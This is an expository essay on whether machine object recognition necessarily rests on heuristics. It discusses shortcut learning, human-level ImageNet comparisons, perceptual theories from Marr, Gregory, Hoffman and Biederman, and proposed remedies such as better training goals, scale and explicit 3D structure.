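# Must Machine Vision Rest on Heuristics? Shortcuts, Human-Level Recognition and What Removes the Errors

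## What the question means: recognition, heuristics and characteristic failures

Object recognition is the task of naming what an image shows, such as a cat, a bus or a letter opener. People do it in a fraction of a second and from almost any angle. Computers did it poorly until 2012, when AlexNet won the yearly contest on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million training images. AlexNet cut the contest's error rate from 25.8% to 16.4% (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*). Like every later winner, it was a deep neural network, a very large collection of simple units joined by adjustable connections, or weights. Within three years such networks matched the score of a practised person, but they also make errors that hardly any person would make. On one view, these errors are unavoidable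 because any recogniser has to use rules of thumb. On another, they result from how engineers now train or build the networks, and better methods could remove them.

### From pixels to an answer

A computer represents a photograph as a grid of numbers. A photograph at the common working size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. The network converts these numbers into one score per class.

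A convolutional network does this with small filters, which are grids of weights, often three by three. The network lays a filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and sets negative sums to zero. Repeating this at every position produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges and patches of colour. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, so it responds to combinations of edges over a wider area. After many layers, the network condenses the maps into a score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

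A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, for instance 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. In every layer, it computes how much each patch should influence each other patch, and updates each list with a weighted mix of all the rest. Opposite corners of the image can therefore affect each other in the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network this takes several layers.

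A vision-language model feeds the output of such an image network into a language model, which handles it like words in a prompt and writes an answer. (Related models, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, only measure how well an image fits each of several captions.) Free-text answers are hard to score. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared ways of converting them into ImageNet's classes. On the same photographs, the open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when it had to reproduce a name from the full list of class names exactly, 52.7% when the researchers replaced any answer off the list with the nearest one on it, and 62.0% when it answered freely and they matched every answer to the nearest class name.

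The weights come from training. The network begins with random ones, receives a labelled photograph and gives the correct label some probability p. The usual penalty, or loss, is −log p: about 0.01 if p is 0.99, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Over N photographs x with labels y, training looks for weights θ that make the average small:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

The method is gradient descent. A computer works out how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with fresh batches of images many thousands of times, so the average error falls. A vision-language model learns to write in much the same way, but it predicts the next word instead of the class.

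The formula does not measure what an answer is based on. A cue is any property of the image that helps predict the label, such as the animal's outline, the texture of its coat or the lawn behind it, and using any of these lowers the loss. When several cues predict the label equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which it learns to use.

### Heuristics, shortcuts and characteristic failures

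A heuristic is a rule for labelling an image from its features that works because scenes usually follow a pattern, and fails when they don't. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes a strong network that labelled a photograph of a desk with a screen and a mouse "desktop computer", though no such computer was in view. Inferring the computer from those objects would have given the right answer for most desks.

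A shortcut is a heuristic that scores well on the training data and on tests from the same source, but fails on other cases its makers meant it to handle. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported the experiment in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a convolutional network on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured how often the network ranked a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score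 1. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two institutions, where ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, scored 0.861. On scans from Indiana, the network scored 0.815.

A second network, trained only to identify the hospital from the scan, was right on more than 99.9% of scans from both institutions. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital. To find out whether the pneumonia network used this information, Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall rate of disease and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana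 figures are rough because that set held only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the imbalance clearly raised the score on the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana.

Geirhos and colleagues write that the network managed this without learning much about pneumonia. That is a little harsh, because the network had a modest skill that the shortcut made look excellent. On scans from a single hospital system, where knowing the hospital is no help, the original network still scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

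A characteristic failure is an error that recurs across systems of one kind, that can be produced on purpose, and that people seldom make. Turning a familiar object to an odd angle is enough to cause one. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a test of eight networks, which named 70 to 80% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. When the experimenters searched for difficult views and tested the networks on those, most scored below 20% and the best stayed below 50%, although the objects were in full sight and people recognise the published examples without effort. Because the views were selected for difficulty, these scores are a poor guide to accuracy on the average street scene.

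Adversarial examples are a purer case. They are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a system misreads them. Given a system f that labels an image x correctly, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a small limit ε at any pixel, that makes f(x + δ) wrong. Wichmann and Geirhos changed each pixel in a photograph of bananas by up to 1% of its range, and a standard convolutional network labelled the result "African crocodile".

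### Why a test from the same source cannot expose a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the images perfectly by shape, by position or by counting white pixels. Any of these rules would also pass a test on new images generated the same way. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

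Test images are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training images, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different source. If two rules give the same answer on every image a source can produce, they get the same score on every test drawn from it, however large. In real collections the rules sometimes disagree, because a few cows do stand on beaches. But if the grass rule and the cow rule disagree on one image in a hundred, their scores differ by at most one percentage point, which someone reading a ranking of models will hardly notice.

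Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, because a network that has learned a shortcut still does well on new images from the same source as its training images, whereas an overfitted network does not. Geirhos and colleagues concede that people decide which rule is the intended one, since nothing in the star and moon images favours shape. Which shortcuts a network can learn also depends on its design. They note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

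### What "human-level" has meant

The human error rate on ImageNet originally came from one person. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes an annotator who practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, that year's winning network, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A second annotator, who had practised less, got 12.0% of a smaller set wrong, and nearly half of those errors came from overlooking that the right class was on the list. A year later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with 4.94% error, the first below the human figure, but added that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. The 0.16-point margin is also less than a third of the sampling error on 1,500 images.

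Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a more careful comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of the researchers trained themselves on the 1,000 classes, and an answer counted as correct if it named anything the image validly showed. The best person reached 97.3% and the best network 95.5%. The team then used ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers had collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The people's scores changed by less than a point, while the networks' scores fell by 5 to 8 points. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of the networks' fall on ImageNetV2 to a larger share of images with several valid labels. That explanation applies most when only one label counts as correct, where the fall is 11 to 14 points. It applies less to the 5-to-8-point fall,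 because Shankar and colleagues had already accepted every valid label.

Networks have since closed the gap on the original images. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake of one large vision transformer and found that 44% were not clear mistakes, which put its accuracy at 97.9%. About 40% of the genuine mistakes would look obviously wrong to a person who knew the classes.

ImageNet's labels are themselves an unreliable measure of recognition. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the standard test images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. With the corrected labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a vision-language model since superseded, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91%. But on single-label images whose old label was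 wrong, GPT-5.4 did better than EVA-02, getting 46% right compared with 36%. Part of a high ImageNet score is probably agreement with the habits of the people who labelled the images. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) supports this. In nearly a third of images with several objects, the official label was not what people picked as the main object, and for some classes networks still predicted the official label.

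So equal accuracy is poor evidence of an equal method. Geirhos and colleagues tell of laboratory rats that seemed to steer through a maze by the colour of its walls, until the experimenters discovered that the animals were smelling the paint. For networks there is a more exact check, which asks whether two observers fail on the same images. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of images by luck alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Error consistency is the agreement beyond luck, as a share of the most there could be:

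κ = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck)

Wichmann and Geirhos report a comparison of 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Two of the networks beat people on overall accuracy, but by this kind of measure even the best networks agreed with people only about half as well as people agreed with one another.

Machines diverge in a similar way when an object's surroundings are removed. In tests by Volkov and colleagues, EVA-02 led the vision-language model Gemma 4 by 16 points on whole photographs. On tight crops around each labelled object, EVA-02 fell to 58%, slightly behind Gemma 4 at 60%. Crops also make small objects harder for anyone to identify, so reliance on context cannot explain the whole fall. But that added difficulty less easily explains why the two models changed order.

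### Three readings of "necessarily"

The claim that machine vision necessarily rests on heuristics can mean three things.

The universal reading covers anything that recognises objects from images, including humans and other animals. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by three of the researchers behind the 2020 paper, leans towards this reading, arguing that a model always decides on reduced information, so some failures should always be expected. A single recogniser that works without heuristics, even an animal, would refute this reading.

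The training reading covers anything that gradient descent produces from photographs. Human vision cannot refute it, because people do not learn that way. A network trained on photographs by gradient descent could refute it if it did not acquire the heuristics.

The present-systems reading covers only networks as engineers now build and train them. It is the easiest to defend and the least informative, because it could be true even if next year's designs are free of the fault. If the universal reading is true, so are the other two, but evidence for the present-systems reading does little to support the broader ones.

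Under each reading, whether heuristics are necessary is a separate question from whether the characteristic failures are. A recogniser might have to use heuristics and still avoid those failures, if its heuristics broke down only where people's do. The steady scores of the five people on ImageNetV2 show that a recogniser can be robust to that particular change of test set, but not whether it relies on heuristics to do so.

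A system is transparent, rather than opaque, to the extent that people can say which computation produced its answers. Transparency is separate from accuracy, because a test score measures how often the answers are right and can be the same whether or not anyone knows how the system reached them.

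## The case that recognition must rest on heuristics

The belief that recognition requires heuristics is older than deep networks. It began in the study of human and animal vision, with the observation that any image could have been produced by more than one scene.

### One image, many scenes

In a simple camera with focal length f, a point at position (X, Y, Z), where Z is its distance from the lens, lands in the image at

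x = fX/Z, y = fY/Z

Multiplying a point's three-dimensional coordinates X, Y and Z by the same number leaves its image coordinates x and y unchanged. A toy car therefore has the same outline in the image as a real car that is twenty times larger and twenty times further away. The psychologist Richard Gregory noted in *Perceptual illusions and brain models* that infinitely many three-dimensional shapes could produce any perspective drawing. Gregory argued that people still read most pictures correctly because the world does not contain every possible shape and there is usually "a best bet".

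Vision scientists express the bet with Bayes' rule. Hoffman and Singh, in *Computational Evolutionary Perception*, give the usual version for a scene s and an image i:

p(s | i) = p(i | s) p(s) / p(i)

The likelihood p(i | s) measures how well the scene would explain the image. The prior p(s) measures how common such scenes are, and p(i) only scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. A round patch that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If bumps and dents are equally common, only an assumption about the lighting can decide between them. An observer who assumes that light comes from above nine times in ten gives the bump a probability of 0.9 and answers "bump" every time. This works well outdoors, but in a room lit from the floor the observer gets every such patch wrong.

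Hoffman and Singh conclude that whatever such an observer assumes, someone could put it in a setting where the assumption is false. The point holds without any probabilities, because if two scenes with different right answers produce the same image, a recogniser that gives one answer per image must be wrong about one of them. Adding a second camera or moving to the side removes some of these ambiguities but not all. The recogniser could decline to answer when an image is ambiguous, but then it would nearly always decline, because a good enough cut-out can imitate almost anything.

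This argument establishes the universal reading, but only in a broad sense of "heuristic". Even an ideal Bayesian observer relies on what is usual, and if that counts as using a heuristic, the universal reading is true almost by definition. People who call machine vision a collection of rules of thumb usually mean many separate rules, each tied to a few features. The Bayesian observer instead has a single model of how scenes produce images. If it learns that the lamp is on the floor, its interpretation of every bump and dent changes at once, whereas in a collection of separate rules, each rule that relied on the lighting would need its own correction. Both kinds of system can make mistakes, so the fact that a system makes them is not evidence that it is one kind rather than the other.

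Ambiguity does not explain the networks' characteristic failures either. People recognised the objects in the published odd-angle images that networks misidentified, so those images must have held enough information for a recogniser with suitable assumptions.

A defender of the necessity view might argue that a fallible recognizer also needs separate rules, because computation is limited. If a scene holds ten objects and each could belong to any of 1,000 classes, there are 10^30 possible combinations of labels, even before counting differences in position or lighting. No real system can score them all, so it needs shortcuts, and quick cues are an obvious choice. I think this shows that some shortcut is needed, but quick cues could just propose a few likely scenes for a fuller model to check against the image. Heuristics would then help choose the candidates without deciding the answer on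 their own.

### Perception as a bag of tricks

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran argued that perception relies on separate rules, a position known as the "bag of tricks" view. The usual reference for it is his editorial *The neurobiology of perception* (1985). According to the summary above his *Scientific American* article *The Perception of Apparent Motion*, when motion is ambiguous the visual system applies "some tricks that reflect a built-in knowledge" of the physical world.

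Churchland, Ramachandran and Sejnowski, in *A Critique of Pure Vision*, describe one of the experiments behind this idea. Two dots at opposite corners of a square alternate with two dots at the other corners. The display is consistent with the dots moving either sideways or up and down. When several such squares flash together, observers always see either all the dots move sideways or all of them move up and down. A rule that neighbouring things tend to move together would produce this result with little computation, and it would usually be right in ordinary scenes.

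Some animals may rely almost entirely on heuristics to see. Hoffman and Singh recount how a house fly controls its flight with a few separate computations. One measures how fast the view is expanding and makes the fly land when the rate is high, while others track small blobs. David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) shaped the modern study of the subject, doubted that the fly had any conception of a surface. But he thought that human vision, unlike the fly's, produces a true description of the shapes and positions of things.

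Churchland and colleagues attacked a version of that account of human vision, which they call "pure vision" and admit is a caricature. In this version, vision builds a complete model of the visible world in stages that run from simple features to recognised objects, and the early stages do not depend on the later ones. They argue instead that vision evolved to guide movement and represents in detail only what matters at the moment. In one kind of experiment they cite, a computer replaced most of a line of text with junk and moved a small window of real text along with the reader's eyes. People read as well through a window of 17 or 18 characters as with the whole line visible, and they never noticed the junk. In their view, the brain can manage with so little detail because the eyes can always look again.

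The evidence counts against the idea that recognition needs a full replica of the scene, but it does not show that recognition is a collection of tricks, because recognition could still use a partial model. Some of the evidence even suggests that the judgements involved are not separate. The dots in one square appear to move with the dots in the others, and in another experiment a sound that shifts from the left ear to the right makes a blinking dot appear to slide behind a nearby shape. Such dependence would be surprising if each judgement came from its own small rule. Churchland and colleagues themselves stress how interconnected the system is. In monkeys, the connections that run back from later visual areas to earlier ones typically equal or outnumber those that run forward.

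The two pictures may also be compatible. A *Scientific American* article on ambiguity describes object perception as selecting the hallucination that best matches the current input, which is close to the Bayesian account. The article also says that vision is not a single process.

None of this bears directly on any of the three readings, because it concerns how mammals happen to see. At most, it gives the universal reading an example. If the best known recogniser uses heuristics, perhaps every recogniser must. That is a guess based on one branch of evolution, and engineers are free to design recognisers that work differently.

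### Useful percepts and true ones

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman gives an evolutionary reason to expect vision to rely on heuristics. In an essay for the website Edge, he wrote that "perception is useful because it is not veridical", meaning not true to the world. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, and what helps an animal survive depends on its body, its present state and its goals, as well as on the world. Hoffman and Singh report that in simulated evolutionary contests, creatures whose perception followed fitness routinely beat creatures whose perception followed the truth. Most vision researchers agree instead with Marr, as Hoffman once did, that natural selection favoured animals that saw the world more or less as it is.

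For example, suppose the water at a site ranges from 0 to 100 units, and a creature thrives only between 25 and 75 because it goes thirsty below 25 and drowns above 75. The creature can see only two colours. If it sees red below 50 and green above, the colours track the amount of water, but half the sites of each colour are bad for it. If it sees green from 25 to 75 and red everywhere else, it can identify every good site, although it cannot tell too little water from too much.

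Hoffman and Singh argue that the options an observer chooses among need not include the truth. This is a much stronger claim than that perception is fallible, because a Bayesian observer may pick the wrong scene but still has the true one among its options. Hoffman compares percepts to the icons on a computer's desktop, which let people move files without resembling the circuits underneath.

The standard reply is that animals have more than one need. Marr's own remark on why selection would favour objective vision was that "the payoff is more flexibility", at the price of a bigger brain and more time. The example bears this out. Suppose the same creature must also nest where there are fewer than 50 units of water and fish where there are more. The truthful colours are now right every time for both new tasks, and the colours tuned to thirst are no better than chance. Four colours, one for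 each quarter of the range, would serve all three needs, and they would again follow the actual amount of water. Hoffman could answer that evolution might supply a separate percept for every need, as it seems to have done for the fly. That is plausible when the needs are few, and much less so for an animal that keeps finding new uses for what it sees. (Philosophers also object that the theory of evolution rests on observations of animals and fossils, so a general distrust of perception weakens Hoffman's own premises.)

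Most of the metaphysics doesn't matter for machine recognition. People labeled the ImageNet photographs by looking at them, so if a cat is only an icon, the machine's task is to sort icons the way people do. The gap between being rewarded and being right about the scene still applies, with low loss as the reward. It gives some support to the training reading where the reward is narrow, as it is with one label per photograph. But the reply also applies, since a network trained for many different uses would gain more from representing the scene itself. Hoffman's argument doesn't support the universal reading, because engineers can choose what to reward.

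### Categories without exact definitions

Marr's "true description" assumes there is a fact about which objects a scene contains. The psychologist Shimon Edelman disputes this, arguing that nameable objects and the boundaries between them are a matter of interpretation and depend on the observer. He thinks this partly explains why Irving Biederman's influential theory that people recognise objects by their three-dimensional parts was not very successful.

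A kitchen chair, a beanbag and a carved tree stump have little shape in common, but people use each of them to seat one person. A doll's chair lacks even that use. No list of visible properties picks out all chairs and nothing else, so a recogniser that goes by appearance has to rely on properties that most chairs have. Categories with sharp definitions can raise the same difficulty, because the definition may not be visual. A banknote, for example, is genuine because of who printed it, so appearance cannot distinguish it from a perfect forgery.

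The banknote example repeats the underdetermination argument, since two objects look the same but need different answers. It supports the universal reading and proves just as little about separate rules. The chair example raises a different problem, vagueness. At the border of a vague category, there may be no right answer for a recogniser to miss. People disagree there too, for example about when dough becomes a bagel, the question in the title of the paper by Vasudevan and colleagues. But most of the characteristic failures, such as confusing a bunch of bananas with a crocodile, are not border cases.

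The lack of a definition also doesn't dictate how a recogniser classifies an object. It could estimate the object's size and three-dimensional shape, then use these to determine whether a person could sit on it. The last step would be vague, but it would not depend on the fabric's pattern or on a nearby dining table.

Vagueness does matter in how engineers specify the task. Because nobody can write down the rule for "chair", engineers convey it through labelled photographs, and a finite set of photographs always fits several rules, as the stars and moons did. This gives the training reading some indirect support, because it explains how a model can learn an unintended rule, though not why training would favour that rule over the intended one.

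### Networks as collections of shallow patterns

A more recent case starts from trained networks. In *Gradient Dissent*, the appendix to his book *Better Without AI*, the writer and former AI researcher David Chapman (2025) argues that image classifiers get their power from checking in parallel for "a vast number of simple, shallow patterns".

Engineers had built something like this on purpose long before. SEEMORE, which Bartlett Mel described in 1995, recognised objects with a shallow but very wide network of simple filters. Its 100 objects ranged from soup cans to neckties and bunches of grapes. So many simple checks together can be enough for a good deal of recognition, though this doesn't show that they are the only way to do it.

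Chapman cites a 2015 blog post about a leopard-print sofa, which illustrates his point well. Detectors for dark spots on a tawny background will add up to "leopard" unless something else in the network gives enough weight to the armrests. He also cites *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, in which Carter, Jain and colleagues found that convolutional networks with high scores on popular benchmarks could stay accurate without the features a person would consider meaningful. Patterns that look like nonsense to people served as strong evidence for a class.

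Part of Chapman's evidence is not secure. It comes from experiments with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that such a test forces a choice between two cues and ignores others, such as colour. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, responds to the suspicion that networks cheat by presenting the view that they may legitimately use a pattern people fail to notice if it predicts the class. It cites a model that researchers trained only on adversarial examples and that still did well on ordinary test images, so the patterns in those examples must have carried real information. I find this a convincing defence of the networks' intelligence, but it does not show that they avoid heuristics, since a cue can be informative and still fail as soon as someone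 disturbs it.

Chapman's summary limits the claim to "these systems, at least". This is the present-systems reading, and it is reasonable for the classifiers he discusses. *Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2* (Arnold and Chapman, 2024) goes further and calls neural networks "unfixably unreliable". That claim would require at least the training reading, and a list of failures in existing classifiers, however long, cannot show that every other way of training would have produced them too.

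Some people who study how neural networks work internally hold a still more general view, called the heuristics hypothesis. They think every neural network is a collection of small functions, each simple enough for a person to understand. For example, one function might raise the score for "dog" whenever earlier functions have found a dog's ear and a dog's snout. On this view, each layer contains many such functions, later functions use the results of earlier ones, and the network handles new cases by combining them in new ways. Even planning or a model of the world would consist of heuristics.

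This description is too broad, because any computation fits it if the bag can be any size. A pocket calculator consists of logic gates, each simpler than the dog rule, and it correctly adds any two numbers that fit on its display. Nobody would call its addition a rule of thumb. In a related observation, Marr wrote that a mathematical formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that roughly carries it out and a silicon chip built to do the same have a similar function at the most general level. A network made entirely of simple parts might likewise apply one coherent model of scenes.

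The hypothesis is testable only if it limits how the parts combine. For example, each local pattern might contribute to the classification independently of the others, so rearranging the pieces of an image should hardly change the answer. Researchers can test this in individual networks, and a positive result would support the hypothesis for the present systems they tested. To extend it to everything gradient descent could produce, they would also need to explain why training settles on such patterns when a better rule fits the same photographs.

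## The case that the heuristics are avoidable

Many researchers think engineers can eliminate machine vision's characteristic failures, but they disagree about the cause. Some blame the training images and objectives, and others blame too little data and networks that are too small. A third group thinks recognition needs an explicit representation of parts, surfaces and space, which present networks lack. These diagnoses are compatible, and some researchers have defended more than one, but each leads to a testable prediction.

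### Richer experience and better goals

Geirhos and colleagues traced shortcuts to four things that together set a network's inductive bias: its architecture, its training data, its loss function and the procedure that adjusts its weights. A network learns to recognize cows by the grass around them because grass is easy to detect and relying on it already lowers the loss. With different data or a different loss function, another rule might be easier to learn. This is the training view, which differs from the training reading, the claim that gradient descent from photographs always produces heuristics.

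Part of the argument is that a network's reliance on heuristics depends on what it is trained to do. Training on labels rewards any feature that separates the classes. A patch of skin is enough to tell a cat from an elephant, so the network doesn't need to represent where the legs are. A network trained to reproduce the whole image must also put the legs in the right place. However, Geirhos and colleagues warn that learning to generate images does not by itself enable a network to cope with unfamiliar ones.

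The other part concerns experience. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that more of the same data is not enough, because photographers' habits persist however large the collection. Animal pictures, for instance, are often portraits with a blurred background, so the blur helps to predict an animal. Separate photographs also don't show that two different views belong to the same chair, which a viewer can learn by moving around it.

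A study of gloss gives the view some support. Storrs and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained without labels reproduced people's misjudgements of how glossy a surface is, while networks trained with labels did not. The training goal can therefore change which errors a network makes, although judging gloss is a very different task from naming objects.

Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) put the view most directly in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*. Present networks mostly learn to recognise static images, they argue, so we should not expect them to succeed at other visual tasks without different, "perhaps radically" different, training or goals, just as nobody would expect a model of motion perception to predict brightness illusions. But they also write that they do not know whether deep networks will be enough, and they list causal models, generative models and symbolic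 computation as possible additions. The 2020 paper allowed that overcoming shortcuts entirely may be impossible. The claim that better training would remove all shortcuts is therefore stronger than what its best-known defenders have claimed.

The view is also hard to refute. As Wichmann and Geirhos point out, one network's failure does not rule out success with other data or another loss, so a defender can always ask for richer experience. The view becomes testable once its defenders specify what experience would be enough. If they specified many views of many objects, and networks trained that way still failed at odd angles, the view would be wrong about that failure. The title of *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) describes the kind of result the view predicts.

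One experiment counts against a simple version of the remedy. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), the psychologists Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues describe how Malhotra's team took a convolutional network that had learned to rely on shape and froze 49 of its 50 layers. They then taught it new classes that it could recognise either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. The network relied on the other feature, whereas people relied on shape and could not learn some of the other features at all. Bowers and colleagues take this as evidence that a different training history does not explain the difference between people and networks. But the frozen layers must still have carried the colour, or the one free layer could not have found it, and the earlier training had again used labelled still images. The result shows that a preference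 for shape does not necessarily carry over to new tasks, but it is weaker evidence about a network that learns by moving through the world.

### More data and larger models

The scale view grew partly out of a comparison of 52 networks with 90 people by Geirhos and his colleagues. In *Do machines see like humans?*, Geirhos (2022) reports that they had not expected the amount of training data to matter more than the type of model, but it did. The most successful networks did not closely resemble the brain. Geirhos compares engineers who copy biology to inventors who built flapping wings, whereas aeroplanes succeeded by using the principles of flight without imitating birds.

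The same researcher had co-written the 2020 warning that shortcuts do not disappear as datasets grow. The two statements are compatible because distorted photographs test for only some of the failures and "accidental correlation" can mean two things.

Suppose a speck of dust appears in half of all photographs, whatever they show. In a set of 100 cats and 100 dogs, the share with a speck will typically differ between the classes by about 7 percentage points by chance, and a network could exploit the difference. With a million of each, the typical difference is 0.07 points. Chance differences shrink with the square root of the number of images, so a large dataset breaks correlations of this kind. But cows often appear on grass because they graze, so a larger sample from the same source only measures that correlation more precisely.

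A defender of scale can reply that the number of exceptions also grows with the dataset. If one cow photograph in 100 has no grass, a set of 1,000 contains ten exceptions, which a network can memorise. A set of 100 million contains a million, and learning what a cow looks like may be the easiest way to get them right. The exceptions still make up only 1% of the cow photographs, so the network must be large enough, and train for long enough, to gain from that last 1%. This would explain why defenders of scale call for larger models as well as more data. In practice, bigger collections also tend to draw on more varied sources, and an improvement that came from the variety would support the training view just as well.

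Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu gave the main argument against relying on scale in The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* (2019). They argued that objects, viewpoints, backgrounds and obstructions combine in too many ways for any dataset to represent. If an object has 32 pieces and any of them can be hidden, there are 2^32 patterns of visible pieces, or about 4.3 billion, for that one object from a single angle. That is more than the 3.6 billion images in one of the largest training sets that Wichmann and Geirhos mention. In one of Yuille and Liu's examples, a guitar pasted into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle led a network to label the monkey a person and the guitar a bird.

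A network that learned the pieces separately would not need to see every combination, so the count alone does not settle the matter. Bowers and colleagues cite experiments in which Montero's team trained networks to reproduce pictures of simple shapes. The training pictures showed the shapes in every position, except that squares never appeared on the right, and the networks then failed to reproduce a square there. This supports Yuille and Liu, at least for the networks and toy images in those experiments. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals shows that a network can learn a shortcut even in medical imaging, which Yuille and Liu expected to escape the problem because anatomy varies so little.

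A failure that stayed just as common while data and models grew a thousandfold would refute the scale view. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, found that larger networks and artificially varied training images did not fully prevent shortcuts based on particular bands of fine or coarse detail. That finding is compatible with a slow decline, but the rate of decline matters in practice. If an error rate started at 20% and halved with every tenfold increase in scale, getting it below 1% would take five such increases, or 100,000 times the original scale.

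### Parts, surfaces and space

The third and oldest diagnosis comes from Marr's *Vision*, which divides seeing into stages that each make some fact about the scene explicit. The first stage finds edges, bars and blobs in the grid of brightness values and groups them into a "primal sketch". The second uses this sketch and other clues, such as motion and the difference between the two eyes' views, to work out the distance and slant of each visible surface. Marr called the result the 2½-D sketch because it leaves out the sides that face away. The last stage describes the whole object in three dimensions, as a hierarchy of simple volumes. For example, a person is roughly a cylinder, which divides into a trunk and limbs, and an arm divides again into upper arm, forearm and hand. Recognition means matching this description to a stored one.

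In such a system, the texture of an elephant's hide helps show how the surface slants but is not direct evidence for "elephant". The final description uses coordinates fixed to the object, so it should not change when the object turns.

Biederman's recognition by components (1987) needs less information. It describes objects with about 36 simple volumes called geons, such as bricks, cones and curved cylinders. Their edges have properties that rarely arise by accident of viewpoint. For example, parallel lines in an image usually come from parallel edges in the world. The relations between the parts matter as much as the parts. A cylinder with a curved handle on its side is a cup, but with the handle on top it is a bucket. Biederman counted about 58 ways of combining two geons, which gives roughly 75,000 two-part objects (36 × 36 × 57.6). He estimated that people can tell apart about 30,000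 objects.

The deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's makers, has a related proposal, which puts the advantage in a formula:

(part relative to camera) = (whole relative to camera) × (part relative to whole)

Each term is a transformation that combines a position and an orientation. Moving the camera changes the first two terms but not the last, provided the object is rigid. A network that stored the last term could recognise a chair from an angle it had never seen.

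Analysis by synthesis is another way to reach an explicit account. The recogniser guesses a scene, works out what image that scene would produce, compares it with the actual image and revises the guess. In Bayesian terms, the comparison supplies the likelihood of the image given the scene, p(i | s). A leopard-print sofa would be less of a problem, because "leopard" explains the spots but not the armrests. Yuille and Liu think such models would be harder to fool and easier to diagnose. They also admit that the models are hard to learn, and that realistic probabilities were then available only for images of a few things, such as faces, letters and regular textures.

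Some evidence suggests that people infer three-dimensional structure. Erdogan and Jacobs (2017) compared how people and several models judged the similarity of unfamiliar objects built from blocks. According to Bowers and colleagues, the best deep network agreed with people 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A Bayesian model that inferred three-dimensional shape agreed 87% of the time. Block objects suit such a model better than something like a cat does, so its advantage may be smaller for everyday things.

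Explicit structure does not eliminate heuristics. Two rods can look parallel from one viewpoint without being parallel, and methods that recover depth from two eyes commonly assume that surfaces are mostly smooth. Bowers and colleagues accept that human vision relies on heuristics too. Those heuristics concern how edges and surfaces behave in general, whereas a shortcut concerns the usual setting or coat of one class. On the structure view, recognition avoids shortcuts but still relies on heuristics, which is consistent with the universal reading in its broad sense.

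### The dispute over "deep problems"

Bowers and colleagues objected to the common practice of ranking networks as models of human vision by how well they predict brain recordings and human answers. In one of their examples, Dujmović's team trained a network on photographs with an added patch of pixels whose position indicated the class. When the patches were suitably placed, the network's internal responses resembled recordings from monkey visual cortex as closely as a normally trained network's did. Bowers and colleagues concluded that only controlled experiments, which change one property of an image at a time, can show what a network uses.

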